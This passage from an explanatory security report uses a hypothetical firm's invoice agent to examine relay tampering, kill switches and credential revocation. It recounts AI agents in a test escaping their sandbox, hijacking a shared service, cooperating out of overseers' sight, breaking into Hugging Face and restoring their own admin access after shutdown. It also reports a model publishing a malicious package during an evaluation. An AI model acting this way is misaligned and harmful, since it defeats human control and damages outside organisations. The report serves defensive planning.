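Tarnfield should first check for a cause on its own side by repeating the test with the platform version and tool descriptions it used for the baseline. If the score is still 91%, it can send the same prompts directly to the provider. It would need its own account with the provider, which it should open before an incident.

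If the direct route scores 96% and the relay 91%, the relay is probably causing the difference. It may be using another model, adding instructions or unintentionally introducing errors when it converts requests between formats. If both routes score 91%, the change is probably at the provider. Tarnfield could then check for an announced update and ask the provider about the change, but its own test can't distinguish an unannounced update from an intrusion.

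To check for model substitution, Tarnfield would make the same comparison using prompts on which the expensive model and its likely cheaper substitutes give different answers. It would run each prompt several times, both through the relay and directly. If the relay's answers consistently resemble a cheaper model's, Tarnfield has good evidence of a swap. Asking the model its name is little help because the relay can change the answer.

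Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the cheaper model chooses the right tool 80% of the time, a relay would have to send it about 31% of requests to lower the overall score from 96% to 91%. If the relay sent it only 5%, the score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, and Tarnfield would need about 13,500 prompts in each run to expect a z of 3.2.

Tarnfield could also send important requests to a second provider and compare the results. The wording would differ between models, but a payment draft for invoice 4471 should contain the same amount and account number. The second request has to avoid the first relay, or the same attacker could change both results. Using a second provider costs more, gives another company access to Tarnfield's invoices and will flag some ordinary model errors, so it makes most sense for payments.

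These tests work best against changes that affect many requests. A relay that changes one payment in 10,000 would barely change the score. It could also recognise the fixed prompts and pass them through unchanged, so Tarnfield should add new ones regularly and send them from its normal account, mixed with real work. If the relay only copies data, the answers stay the same, and only a canary credential might expose the copying, if the thief tries to use it.

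### Signed responses and sealed relays

Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, much as mail servers sign email to show which domain sent it. According to Crosley, the signature would cover the model's identity, the tool name, the arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a random number supplied by the customer, which prevents a relay from reusing an old response. Tarnfield's platform would check the signature before running the tool call. If the relay had changed the account number in a payment draft, the check would fail. The signed model name would also expose a relay that had substituted a cheaper model.

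Signatures would not keep anything secret, because the relay reads the request before the provider signs the response. The proposed signature also doesn't appear to cover the request, so a relay could add an instruction to the prompt and the provider would sign the model's genuine response to the altered prompt. Including a hash of the request in the signature would close this gap, if the platform checked the hash against the request it had sent. A signature would still be valid if an intruder at the provider had changed the response before signing, or if the model had a backdoor.

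Many agents receive a response in pieces, and Xie and colleagues point out that an agent may act on an early piece before a signature arrives at the end. To prevent this, the platform would have to wait for the complete response.

Xie and colleagues suggest a different solution that needs no help from the provider. They put the part of the relay that handles text inside a secure enclave, an area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The customer's software sends a request only after checking that the enclave is running the exact code the customer approved. The enclave passes text in both directions without changing it and can send it only to addresses fixed in that code. The operator's other software still chooses the account and handles billing, but never sees the conversation.

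In tests, this design blocked all four types of attack that Liu and colleagues had defined, including the theft of secrets from requests. It added about six milliseconds per request, and its trusted part has 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to review. To see whether a customer could delegate that review to an AI coding agent, the researchers planted ten security flaws in the code. One agent found eight and another found all ten.

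The operator can still see the size and timing of messages and refuse service. The design also depends on the enclave's hardware being secure. Tarnfield would need its relay operator to adopt the design, but it could remove the relay without the operator's help by connecting directly to the provider. It would then have to manage its own provider keys and arrange its own fallback, and it would still have to trust the provider.

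## What does a kill switch stop, and what keeps running?

Tarnfield may know that something is wrong long before it knows which supplier is responsible. A kill switch would let it stop an agent, a tool or a model route immediately and investigate afterwards. But vendors use the term for very different mechanisms, each of which leaves something running.

### Levels of shutdown

Many of these switches sit in a gateway that the agent's traffic has to pass through. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes several for a gateway between agents and their plugins. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, from the software company MuleSoft, describes a switch between agents and their models. Okta and Microsoft run login services, so they can refuse to issue an agent new tokens. CrowdStrike, a security company, launched a switch in November 2026 that also controls whether an agent can start on a given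 machine.

| What stops | How it works | Who triggers it, and how fast | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | MintMCP removes it from the tool list and rejects calls to it | Gateway administrator; at the next call | The plugin's other tools and its own program |
| One session | MuleSoft cuts off a single conversation | Operator; immediately | The agent's other sessions |
| One agent's identity | The login service issues no more tokens | Identity administrator; sometimes only when old tokens expire | Issued tokens, and sub-agents with their own identities |
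| One plugin across the organisation | The gateway narrows or deletes access to it | Gateway administrator; at the next call | Copies installed outside the gateway |
| A model route | The relay refuses the agent's requests | Operator; at the next request | Tool calls already sent, and other routes to a model |
| A whole account | The gateway rejects every tool call | Senior administrator; at the next request | Jobs queued in other systems |
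| The machines | Security software blocks the agent and its network access | Authorised administrator; on command | Plugins on vendors' servers, and messages already sent |

To use Okta's kill switch, an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. If Tarnfield's cloud tokens came from Okta, one issued just before the shutdown would work for nearly another hour. The shutdown wouldn't affect the mail authorisation or the relay key, because other companies issued them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. For now, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for a manual shutdown.

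According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator can disable one agent's identity or the blueprint used to create several. A broader policy blocks tokens for every agent identity in the organisation. Microsoft recommends trying such a policy in report-only mode first, which Tarnfield would need to do before an emergency. Agents built with older Microsoft tools may have ordinary application identities, which a policy for agent identities would not cover.

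One part of MuleSoft's product monitors an agent's traffic and flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data. A person reviews the flag and decides whether to quarantine the agent. If they decide to, the second part, Agent Kill Switch, blocks the agent's requests at the relay MuleSoft calls the model proxy. Without a model, the agent can't choose its next step. The operator can restore access just as easily.

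MuleSoft's launch announcement says that a quarantine blocks the agent at every proxy at once. But according to the documentation, the switch works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and an administrator has to apply it to each proxy in advance. Any proxy without it will keep serving the agent. The switch also blocks only exact matches of the agent's identifier, so a sub-agent (one started by the first agent) could continue under its own identifier. By default, the monitor waits an hour before repeating the same kind of alert about the same agent. If Tarnfield's staff missed the first alert, the agent would make 720 calls before the next one.

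In **MintMCP**, an administrator can reject all of an organisation's tool calls with one toggle, and open sessions fail at their next request. The toggle doesn't shut down the plugins themselves. Tarnfield's accounting plugin runs as a program on the platform's own machine, so hidden code in it could keep reading files after the calls stop.

Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike's kill switch terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. According to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, the software currently stops a running agent at a gateway, and CrowdStrike plans to add termination on the machine itself.

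### What has already left the platform

A kill switch can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that stopping an agent also may not cancel a payment instruction it has sent to another system. Someone has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Tarnfield's payment drafts wait for a bookkeeper, who can refuse to release them. But a message that the mail plugin's vendor has queued on its own server may still go out an hour after the agent is stopped.

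Gulf News also describes August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre says that ending an agent's own process may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to cut network access and the links between agents and their models.

Removing software from a registry does not remove the copies customers have already installed. Vercel and GitHub took down the malicious skills from the skills.sh campaign, but Zenity Labs warns that copies may remain in other repositories, on sites that collect skills and on users' machines. TechRadar notes in *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* that anyone who had installed one still had to remove it by hand. Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious code has run.

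Even a fast takedown can come after the damage. SC Media reports that an Anthropic model published a malicious Python package during an evaluation, and that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The agent used credentials from one of them, a security scanner, to enter a security vendor's infrastructure, and removing the package didn't make those credentials safe again.

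Malware can also run again after a shutdown. In May and June 2026, two waves of malware used the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. These files can contain startup hooks, which are commands that run when the assistant opens, so restarting a stopped agent with the same files could restart the malware.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment and, by OpenAI's account, went looking for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in an internal service that they shared. No outside supplier had turned hostile, but the case is a detailed public record of what happens when a company tries to stop agents and only partly succeeds. OpenAI gives this sequence:

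1. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that they didn't need to stop it.
2. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. The next day responders found that the agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the weaknesses they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July.
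3. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new way to exchange messages.
4. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
5. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, the monitoring tool raised another alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

After the first shutdown, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had closed one route but resumed testing with agents that were still inclined to look for others. The incident response leads also didn't yet understand that the agents had been cooperating.

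At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Its monitoring system, which used a language model to sort security signals, detected the intrusion when it connected several of them. It connected them late, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that several security tools had produced signals during the attack without anyone raising their priority. The last action in the attack came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access.

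Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which failed. The few successful steps were hard to find among the failures. Tarnfield's agent makes almost that many calls on an ordinary day, so a high number of actions is by itself a poor reason to stop an agent.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

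OpenAI's shutdown continued after its first stop command. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that everything using that family of models had shut down. On 29 July, they found another copy of a model from the same family still in use and shut it down.

Stopping one group of agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material from the earlier intrusion and used it to make themselves administrators again.

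### What a 30-minute decision costs

OpenAI has since changed its response. It now monitors its models' written reasoning and tool actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. It pages people at any hour for the most serious alerts. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

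OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but an earlier alert isn't enough on its own. The alert of 27 June reached staff two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue. The new rule matters more because responders now have to pause when they are unsure.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent. The number of calls it makes before a stop takes effect is:

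calls = calls per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to take effect)

At 12 calls a minute, Tarnfield's agent makes 360 more calls if someone takes 30 minutes to decide to stop it. If the alert takes 30 minutes to arrive, the agent makes another 360. If the stop depends on a 60-minute token expiring, the agent could make up to 720 calls after the decision, for a total of up to 1,440. On 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to get from the alert to the first stop. Tarnfield's agent would make about 4,000 calls in that time.

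Most of these calls would be harmless. If one in a hundred drafts a payment or sends mail to a new address, three or four of the 360 calls would do so. Tarnfield could also pause calls of these two kinds as soon as an alert arrives, then use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume them. A false alarm would then delay a few payments and emails by half an hour, which hardly matters when suppliers usually wait weeks to be paid.

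### Automatic or human triggering

An automatic switch acts without waiting for a person to decide, so its value depends on the detector that triggers it. Suppose a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate paused Tarnfield's agent at every alert, and a person took five minutes to clear each one. The agent would work for about eight minutes between pauses and spend more than a third of its time paused. Limiting the automatic pause to the riskiest 1% of calls would make false stops rare.

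Detectors also miss attacks, and an attack that nobody detects will not set off a kill switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

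Kill switches that activate on a simple condition are more reliable, though each covers less. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a kill switch that disables an agent's trigger, the event that starts it, when the agent runs too many times on the same records. ServiceNow designed it to prevent wasted spending, and it would stop an agent caught in a loop but not a plugin that copied each invoice once.

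In ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, Check Point, a security company that sells its own controls for agents, argues that a system should stop a hijacked agent automatically because people can't react quickly enough. If an agent merely pursues its task too persistently, Check Point recommends steering it towards a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without controls. Check Point also warns that users will work around a system that interrupts them too often.

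Responders often can't tell these cases apart at first. Tarnfield could instead automate only narrow stops with clear triggers. It could pause the whole agent if anything uses a canary credential, since no legitimate component needs one. It could disable a tool if its description changes, and block a payment if the account number is unknown. A person would decide on anything broader. This would also limit what an attacker gains by setting off false alarms to hold up Tarnfield's invoices.

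### A full stop or a staged one

A full stop is easier to get right because nobody has to know which component is hostile, but it also stops the useful work. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt a company's workflows. Tarnfield can survive a day without its agent if bookkeepers still know how to process invoices by hand. A hospital or a payment processor might do more harm by stopping everything than by running with reduced functions.

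A staged stop turns off the most dangerous abilities first. Tarnfield could block payment drafts and outgoing mail while the agent continues to read invoices and answer bookkeepers' questions. This read-only mode would prevent a poisoned tool description from redirecting a payment. It would do much less against a component that steals data, because the agent would keep passing data to that component.

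| Suspected component | What read-only mode leaves open | A narrower stop than shutting everything down |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting plugin | Hidden code can copy files and return false data | End the plugin's process and block its network access |
| Mail plugin | The vendor can still read the mailbox | Withdraw the mail authorisation |
| Relay | The operator still sees every request | Block the relay and connect directly to the provider |
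| Main model | A backdoor can hide data in an ordinary-looking query | Switch to a different model |
| Mail classifier | It can still accept a forged invoice | Have staff sort the mail |

These narrower stops work only if Tarnfield has identified the right component. If it suspects the relay but the accounting plugin is the malicious component, connecting directly to the provider leaves the plugin running. A sensible rule would be to start with a full stop when the cause is unknown, then restore functions one at a time as evidence clears each component. If the agent's work is too important to stop completely, the organisation should at least turn off everything that moves money, deletes records or sends data outside.

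MuleSoft recommends deciding in advance what a soft and a hard stop mean for each important agent. Tarnfield's plan should include the manual procedure that replaces the agent, because someone else may also stop the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, would require developers to slow, suspend or shut down a system that risked causing catastrophic damage, ITPro reports. If the provider shut down the model in an emergency, Tarnfield's agent would stop too.

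### Does the switch always come too late?

Something harmful has usually happened by the time anyone presses a kill switch. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. On this view, money for kill switches would be better spent on detection.

A kill switch can limit harm even if it is used after the first harmful act. Suppose Tarnfield's agent sends two emails a minute and a hostile plugin copies each one. Stopping the plugin after 30 minutes won't recover the 60 emails already copied, but it will keep the plugin from copying another 2,880 a day.

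How much a kill switch helps depends on the kind of harm. Stopping early helps a great deal when the harm accumulates, as with copied emails, but a single stolen credential can do most of its damage at once. At Hugging Face, one credential gave the agents administrative access across several groups of machines, according to noze. Tarnfield has to limit that kind of loss beforehand by keeping permissions narrow and having a bookkeeper approve payments.

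MuleSoft argues that people use a kill switch earlier when it is easy to reverse, because a mistaken stop causes seconds of downtime instead of a weekend of cleanup. That seems right for a read-only pause. MuleSoft also promises to return an agent to its exact state before the stop, but it can't undo changes made elsewhere during the pause. A supplier may have changed an order, for example, so someone should check for stale tasks before resuming the agent.

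### What the switch must not depend on

Telling the agent to stop in its prompt doesn't work as a kill switch, because a compromised model may ignore the instruction and a hostile relay can delete it before the model receives it. An off button on a plugin vendor's website is also unreliable, since the vendor may show the plugin as disabled while its server keeps running.

MuleSoft's gateway switch works inside a relay, so it is useful against a hostile plugin or a misbehaving agent. If a relay is itself compromised, as LiteLLM was twice in 2026, whoever controls it can ignore the switch. Tarnfield would then need to block the relay's address with a firewall that the relay's operator can't change.

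The agent must not be able to reach the controls either. During the delay on 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that agents may attack the control systems, and to use several independent controls. MintMCP keeps its administration pages and logs on a separate path, so they stay available after a shutdown. Its administrative plugin also stays available, which helps responders, but an agent with access to that plugin could keep using it after the shutdown.

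IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer should trigger the kill switch when AI is part of business software. Tarnfield can ask its vendors to help, but it needs a way to stop the agent that works even if none of them responds. At least two employees should be able to end the agent's process, block its network traffic and tell the bank not to accept its drafts, using accounts that the agent has never had access to.

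A company that cuts off its only model provider may also lose the tools it needs to investigate. Hugging Face faced a similar problem when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, because the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers instead.

MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent outside production. When Tarnfield does this, it should save the evidence it would need in a real incident, then check the result in logs that the agent doesn't control, such as those of the mail service and the database. If the database records a query from the accounting plugin two minutes after the stop, the switch didn't stop everything.

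## What does credential rotation cut off, and what survives it?

A kill switch stops Tarnfield's agent, but it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's credentials and uses them from another machine, so Tarnfield also has to invalidate those credentials.

Some credentials expire automatically at a time the issuer set in advance. Revoking a credential ends it sooner, by telling the issuer to stop accepting it. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and retires the old one, but people easily forget the second step. Amazon Web Services lets a user have two working access keys so that programs can switch to the new one without interruption. If an administrator creates a second key and updates the agent platform but doesn't deactivate the first key, a stolen copy of the first key still works.

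### How to cancel each credential

| Credential | How to cancel it | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Delete it at the service that issued it | Usually nothing after a few minutes |
| OAuth grant with a refresh token | Withdraw the grant at the service it opens | Access tokens already issued, until they expire |
| Self-contained access token | Wait for it to expire, unless the receiving service checks for revocation | The token itself, often for up to an hour |
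| Cloud workload identity | Disable it or remove its permissions | Tokens already issued, in some clouds |
| Token-signing key | Remove it from the list of trusted keys | Forged tokens, at any service that still trusts the key |
| Package-publishing token | Delete it at the registry | Releases already installed, and any accounts the thief added |

Tarnfield's mail authorisation is a grant under OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a person's account at another without learning the password. When the employee approved the consent screen, the mail plugin's vendor received a long-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for short-lived access tokens. Tarnfield can withdraw the grant at the mail service without the vendor's help. Under the OAuth revocation standard, RFC 7009, a login service that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from it, but only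 if it can cancel access tokens.

A service that receives an agent's access token often can't tell that the issuer has since disabled the agent, because the token is self-contained. The token lists what its holder may do and when it expires, and carries the issuer's digital signature. The service checks the signature without contacting the issuer, which is fast.

Changing the accounting plugin's database password leaves a similar gap. PostgreSQL and MySQL, two common databases, check a password when a program connects, so open connections survive the change. Tarnfield's administrator has to close those connections too.

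A cloud workload identity is assigned to a program based on where it runs. The cloud gives a token to any code on the right machine that asks for one, so there may be no stored password to replace. Each cloud handles cancelling these tokens differently. On Google Cloud, deleting a service account's key does not cancel short-lived tokens already obtained with it, so an administrator has to disable the account. On AWS, an administrator can add a rule that rejects every session begun before a chosen time. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure caches the tokens of a managed identity, its form of workload identity, for about 24 hours, and customers can't force an early refresh.

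A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token because its holder can make new tokens for many accounts. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers forged tokens this way and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Cancelling forged tokens one at a time is pointless while the attackers can make more, so the issuer must withdraw the key and every service must stop accepting tokens signed with it. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, points out that these services often have different owners, so a defender can rotate a signing key successfully and still leave the attacker with access elsewhere.

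### The 59 minutes after a shutdown

Suppose Tarnfield's agent receives a 60-minute cloud token at minute 9, and an administrator disables the agent at minute 10. As with Okta's kill switch, the token stays valid unless someone revokes it. The time left on the token is:

time left = minute of issue + lifetime − minute of shutdown = 9 + 60 − 10 = 59 minutes

At the agent's normal pace, that is enough for 708 calls. A thief's program could make calls much faster and might copy every stored invoice in the first few minutes.

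The result changes if the receiving service checks for revocation. In introspection, one standard method, the service queries the issuer to check whether a token is still active. If it does this on every request and the administrator has revoked the token, the thief's next attempt after minute 10 fails. If it caches each answer for five minutes to save time, the thief may have until minute 15. Tarnfield can't add this check, because the cloud company runs the storage service, but it can find out before an incident whether the check exists.

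The 59-minute figure also holds only if the thief can't get another token. Suppose the agent's server has malware on it and its own cloud identity, which nobody disabled. Tarnfield disconnects the server at minute 45. A 60-minute token that the malware requested and sent out at minute 44 works until minute 104, more than an hour and a half after the agent's shutdown. Tarnfield should therefore count the 59 minutes from when it closes the last path to new tokens, which may be long after it disables the agent.

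### The Microsoft Agent Framework compromise

In November 2026, an attacker used malware that asked for new tokens in this way. Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents, the kind of package on which Tarnfield's agent loop depends. Its main Python package gets about 192,000 downloads a month. On 17 November an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. Here is the sequence in UTC, from SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) and TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*:

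1. At 20:35, the attacker published version 1.26.1.
2. At 20:57, SafeDep, a security company, flagged it as malicious.
3. At about 21:06, PyPI quarantined it.
4. At 21:08, the attacker published version 1.26.2, with the same malware under different file names.
5. At 21:12, SafeDep flagged that too, and PyPI removed it a few minutes later.

As in the second LiteLLM attack, the malware ran whenever Python started, so installing the package in an automated build was enough to trigger it. The framework kept working normally because both versions still used Microsoft's genuine core package.

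*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that the malware collected settings whose names suggested passwords or keys, including those of up to 300 other running processes. The malware also copied credential files for Azure, Git, Docker and other services, then sent everything in a single request to webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web traffic.

The malware also requested managed-identity tokens from Azure for 12 resources, including Key Vault, where customers store secrets. It requested an identity token from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, and the second version also requested one from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. Azure can be configured to trust a particular build job, and it then exchanges the job's identity token for access to the customer's cloud. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system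 with this ability "is itself a credential". The exchange uses no stored secret, so it would still work after a company replaced all its passwords.

It is unclear whether these requests succeeded. The security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service issued a token. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, the security company JFrog found that the Azure DevOps request was malformed and would have failed. The build's own access token could still have leaked, because some builds store it among the settings the malware copied.

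The number of victims was probably small. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual traffic. Read confirmed that the attacker's webhook.site address captured at most 50 requests, and one machine could have sent several of them. However, a single request from a build server could contain enough credentials to access a company's entire cloud.

The second upload shows that quarantining a release doesn't remove the access the attacker used to publish it. SafeDep found that an account named vibiret had joined PyPI on the day of the attack and was listed as a maintainer of the package. On 18 November, the account could still publish to that project and five related ones. PyPI hasn't released the upload log that would confirm whether this account published the malware.

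This affected even customers who went back to the clean version, 1.26.0. It also installs four of the related packages and accepts any release of them below 2.0. While vibiret kept its access, a malicious release of any of the four would have reached people who believed they had frozen the framework at a safe version. Tarnfield can avoid this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages bring in.

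No such release had appeared by 18 November. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, published on 25 November, Taylor (2026) says the other Python packages were unaffected. The framework's GitHub repository was still offline then, and Microsoft had not explained how the attacker gained publishing rights.

### Rotations that let the attacker back in

The attacker who breached Trivy, the security scanner whose compromise probably led to the first LiteLLM attack, still had working credentials after a rotation. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's developer Aqua Security, reports that the attacker stole a privileged token from Trivy's automated build system in late February 2026. The team disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials, but missed some that the attacker could still use.

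On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that other projects use to run Trivy in their builds, so builds that specified an old, trusted version received malware. Aqua removed the malicious files in about three hours. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two malicious Docker images and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

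Mondoo's entry on the vulnerability, *CVE 2026 33634*, explains the failure of the first rotation slightly differently. The team revoked its credentials over a few days rather than all at once, and during that time the attacker could have used a valid token to steal the replacements.

The same thing could happen at Tarnfield. Suppose a thief has the database password, the relay key and a cloud key with read access to Tarnfield's store of secrets. Tarnfield replaces the password on Monday, the relay key on Tuesday and the cloud key on Wednesday. On Tuesday night the thief uses the old cloud key to read the new password and the new relay key. Both still work after Tarnfield has replaced all three stolen credentials.

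Either explanation would fit what happened at Trivy. A complete inventory of credentials protects against the failure Aqua describes, and revoking them all at once protects against the one in the vulnerability entry.

Techzine reports that TeamPCP, the group linked to the Trivy attack, compromised two build components of the security company Checkmarx in March and published a backdoored version of Checkmarx's plugin for Jenkins, a build system, in May. The attackers changed the description of the plugin's repository to mock Checkmarx for failing "to rotate secrets again". They may have got in with an old credential, but their taunt is the only evidence for that, and they could have stolen a new one.

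Microsoft had a similar experience with another Python package, durabletask. In May 2026, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to upload malicious versions to PyPI. StepSecurity found that on 5 June someone used the same contributor's account to add malicious files directly to the package's GitHub repository. Deleting the PyPI token would not have prevented the June attack, which went through GitHub. No evidence links either attack to the Agent Framework attack.

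### Salesloft Drift: tokens held by a vendor

In August 2025, an attacker used OAuth tokens stolen from one vendor to get into the systems of hundreds of companies. The vendor, the software company Salesloft, sells Drift, an AI chat product that talks to visitors on its customers' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of sales and support cases. Salesloft said the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had granted.

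Google's threat researchers reported that the attacker used these tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Strong passwords and multi-factor authentication did not protect these customers, because a token from an existing grant works without a new login.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, which closed that route for every customer at once. But Drift also connected to other services. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

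Revocation also couldn't protect the secrets inside the exported data. The attacker searched the Salesforce records for passwords and cloud keys, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

Tarnfield's mail plugin vendor holds the same kind of grant. If a thief stole that grant, Tarnfield would need to withdraw it, then search the invoices mailbox for passwords and keys and replace any it found.

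### The order of work

Suppose Tarnfield's agent server installed version 1.26.1 of the Agent Framework package. The steps should come in this order:

1. **Isolate the server.** Tarnfield should cut its network access before anyone runs Python on it. KBY Technologies relays a warning from JFrog that uninstalling the package with pip, Python's standard installer, starts Python and so runs the malware again.

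2. **Close the paths that issue new credentials.** This means disabling the server's cloud identity, pausing automated builds, and removing any account or authorisation that nobody recognises. Otherwise the thief can replace a revoked token with a new one.

3. **Revoke every credential the server could reach, all together.** Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking everything simultaneously before issuing any replacements. The list has to come from what the server could read, because Tarnfield may never learn what the thief actually took.

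4. **Issue replacements from a clean machine.** If an administrator types the new database password into the infected server, the malware can steal it as easily as the old one. The agent itself should restart on a server built from a clean image.

5. **Look for use of the old credentials.** The search should begin when the malicious package arrived and continue at least until the last old token has expired. It should include anything the thief may have created, such as a new login or a rule that forwards mail. Attempts to use a revoked key are useful too, since they reveal that somebody has a copy and where they are connecting from.

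Taylor's instructions to customers list rotation before rebuilding. That order is safe if whoever rotates the credentials works from another machine and keeps the new credentials off the infected one, but a hurried reader might do neither. Help Net Security reports that StepSecurity advises isolating affected machines first. StepSecurity also recommends reviewing each managed identity's roles and which build jobs the cloud trusts, because rotating stored secrets won't cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued.

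Only the relay's operator can replace the relay's key to the model provider, and only the payments plugin's vendor can clean its own servers. Tarnfield can still cancel the credentials it gave them and wait to issue new ones until they explain what they have fixed.

### Why companies leave old credentials working

Revoking a leaked credential can break the systems that use it. GitLab, which runs a platform for storing and building software, describes two ways this causes problems. In the first, nobody wants to interrupt the automated builds that use a leaked token, so the warning sits in a queue while the token keeps working. In the second, someone revokes the token immediately, the builds fail, and a colleague rushing to fix them pastes the new token into a less secure place or a chat thread.

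GitLab is testing a feature that revokes a leaked GitLab token, stores a replacement and has an AI agent update the code without seeing the new token. Revocation is immediate and permanent, and it breaks scripts elsewhere that used the old token, so the owner still needs to know where those scripts are.

Tarnfield might discover that a nightly stock report uses the same database account as the accounting plugin. Revoking the account would stop the report, and a manager might ask for the old password back. Giving each program its own credential would let Tarnfield revoke the plugin's access without stopping the report. Where a service allows it, Tarnfield could also rehearse by disabling a key for an hour on a quiet day to see what fails. AWS, for example, lets an administrator reactivate a disabled access key.

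An incident is a good time to revoke the agent's credentials, because the agent has already stopped and revoking them won't cause another outage. Routine rotation avoids disruption by keeping both the old and new keys valid for a while, but that overlap also lets a thief keep using a stolen key.

Many owners of leaked credentials never revoke them. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports figures from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets. Of the valid secrets GitGuardian discovered in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. If owners had revoked them at a steady rate, half would still work after roughly five years. GitGuardian also found that sorting leaks only by whether the secret still works misses 46% of the critical ones, so a company shouldn't ignore a leaked secret just because a test couldn't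 confirm that it still worked.

Deleting a secret from a file doesn't revoke it either. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that the company had removed from public view but not cancelled. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes a test in which GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository. An AI agent found eight of them in every run where it investigated, including a key that a developer had deleted in the next change.

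Thieves can use a stolen model key themselves or sell access to it. Researchers at Unit 42 told Business Standard that resellers sell discounted access by routing customers' requests through stolen AI accounts, and that some companies lost millions of dollars before they noticed. Tarnfield's relay key never expires, so it should have a spending limit that would stop this kind of abuse even if nobody knew about the theft.

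### The case for short-lived, narrow credentials

A stolen key may work for years if someone has to remember to cancel it, but a token that expires in an hour becomes useless even if its owner never learns of the theft. Paulsen recommends that any credentials used by a build expire within an hour, and that companies delete each build environment after its job. After repeated break-ins, Aqua also began moving away from long-lived tokens.

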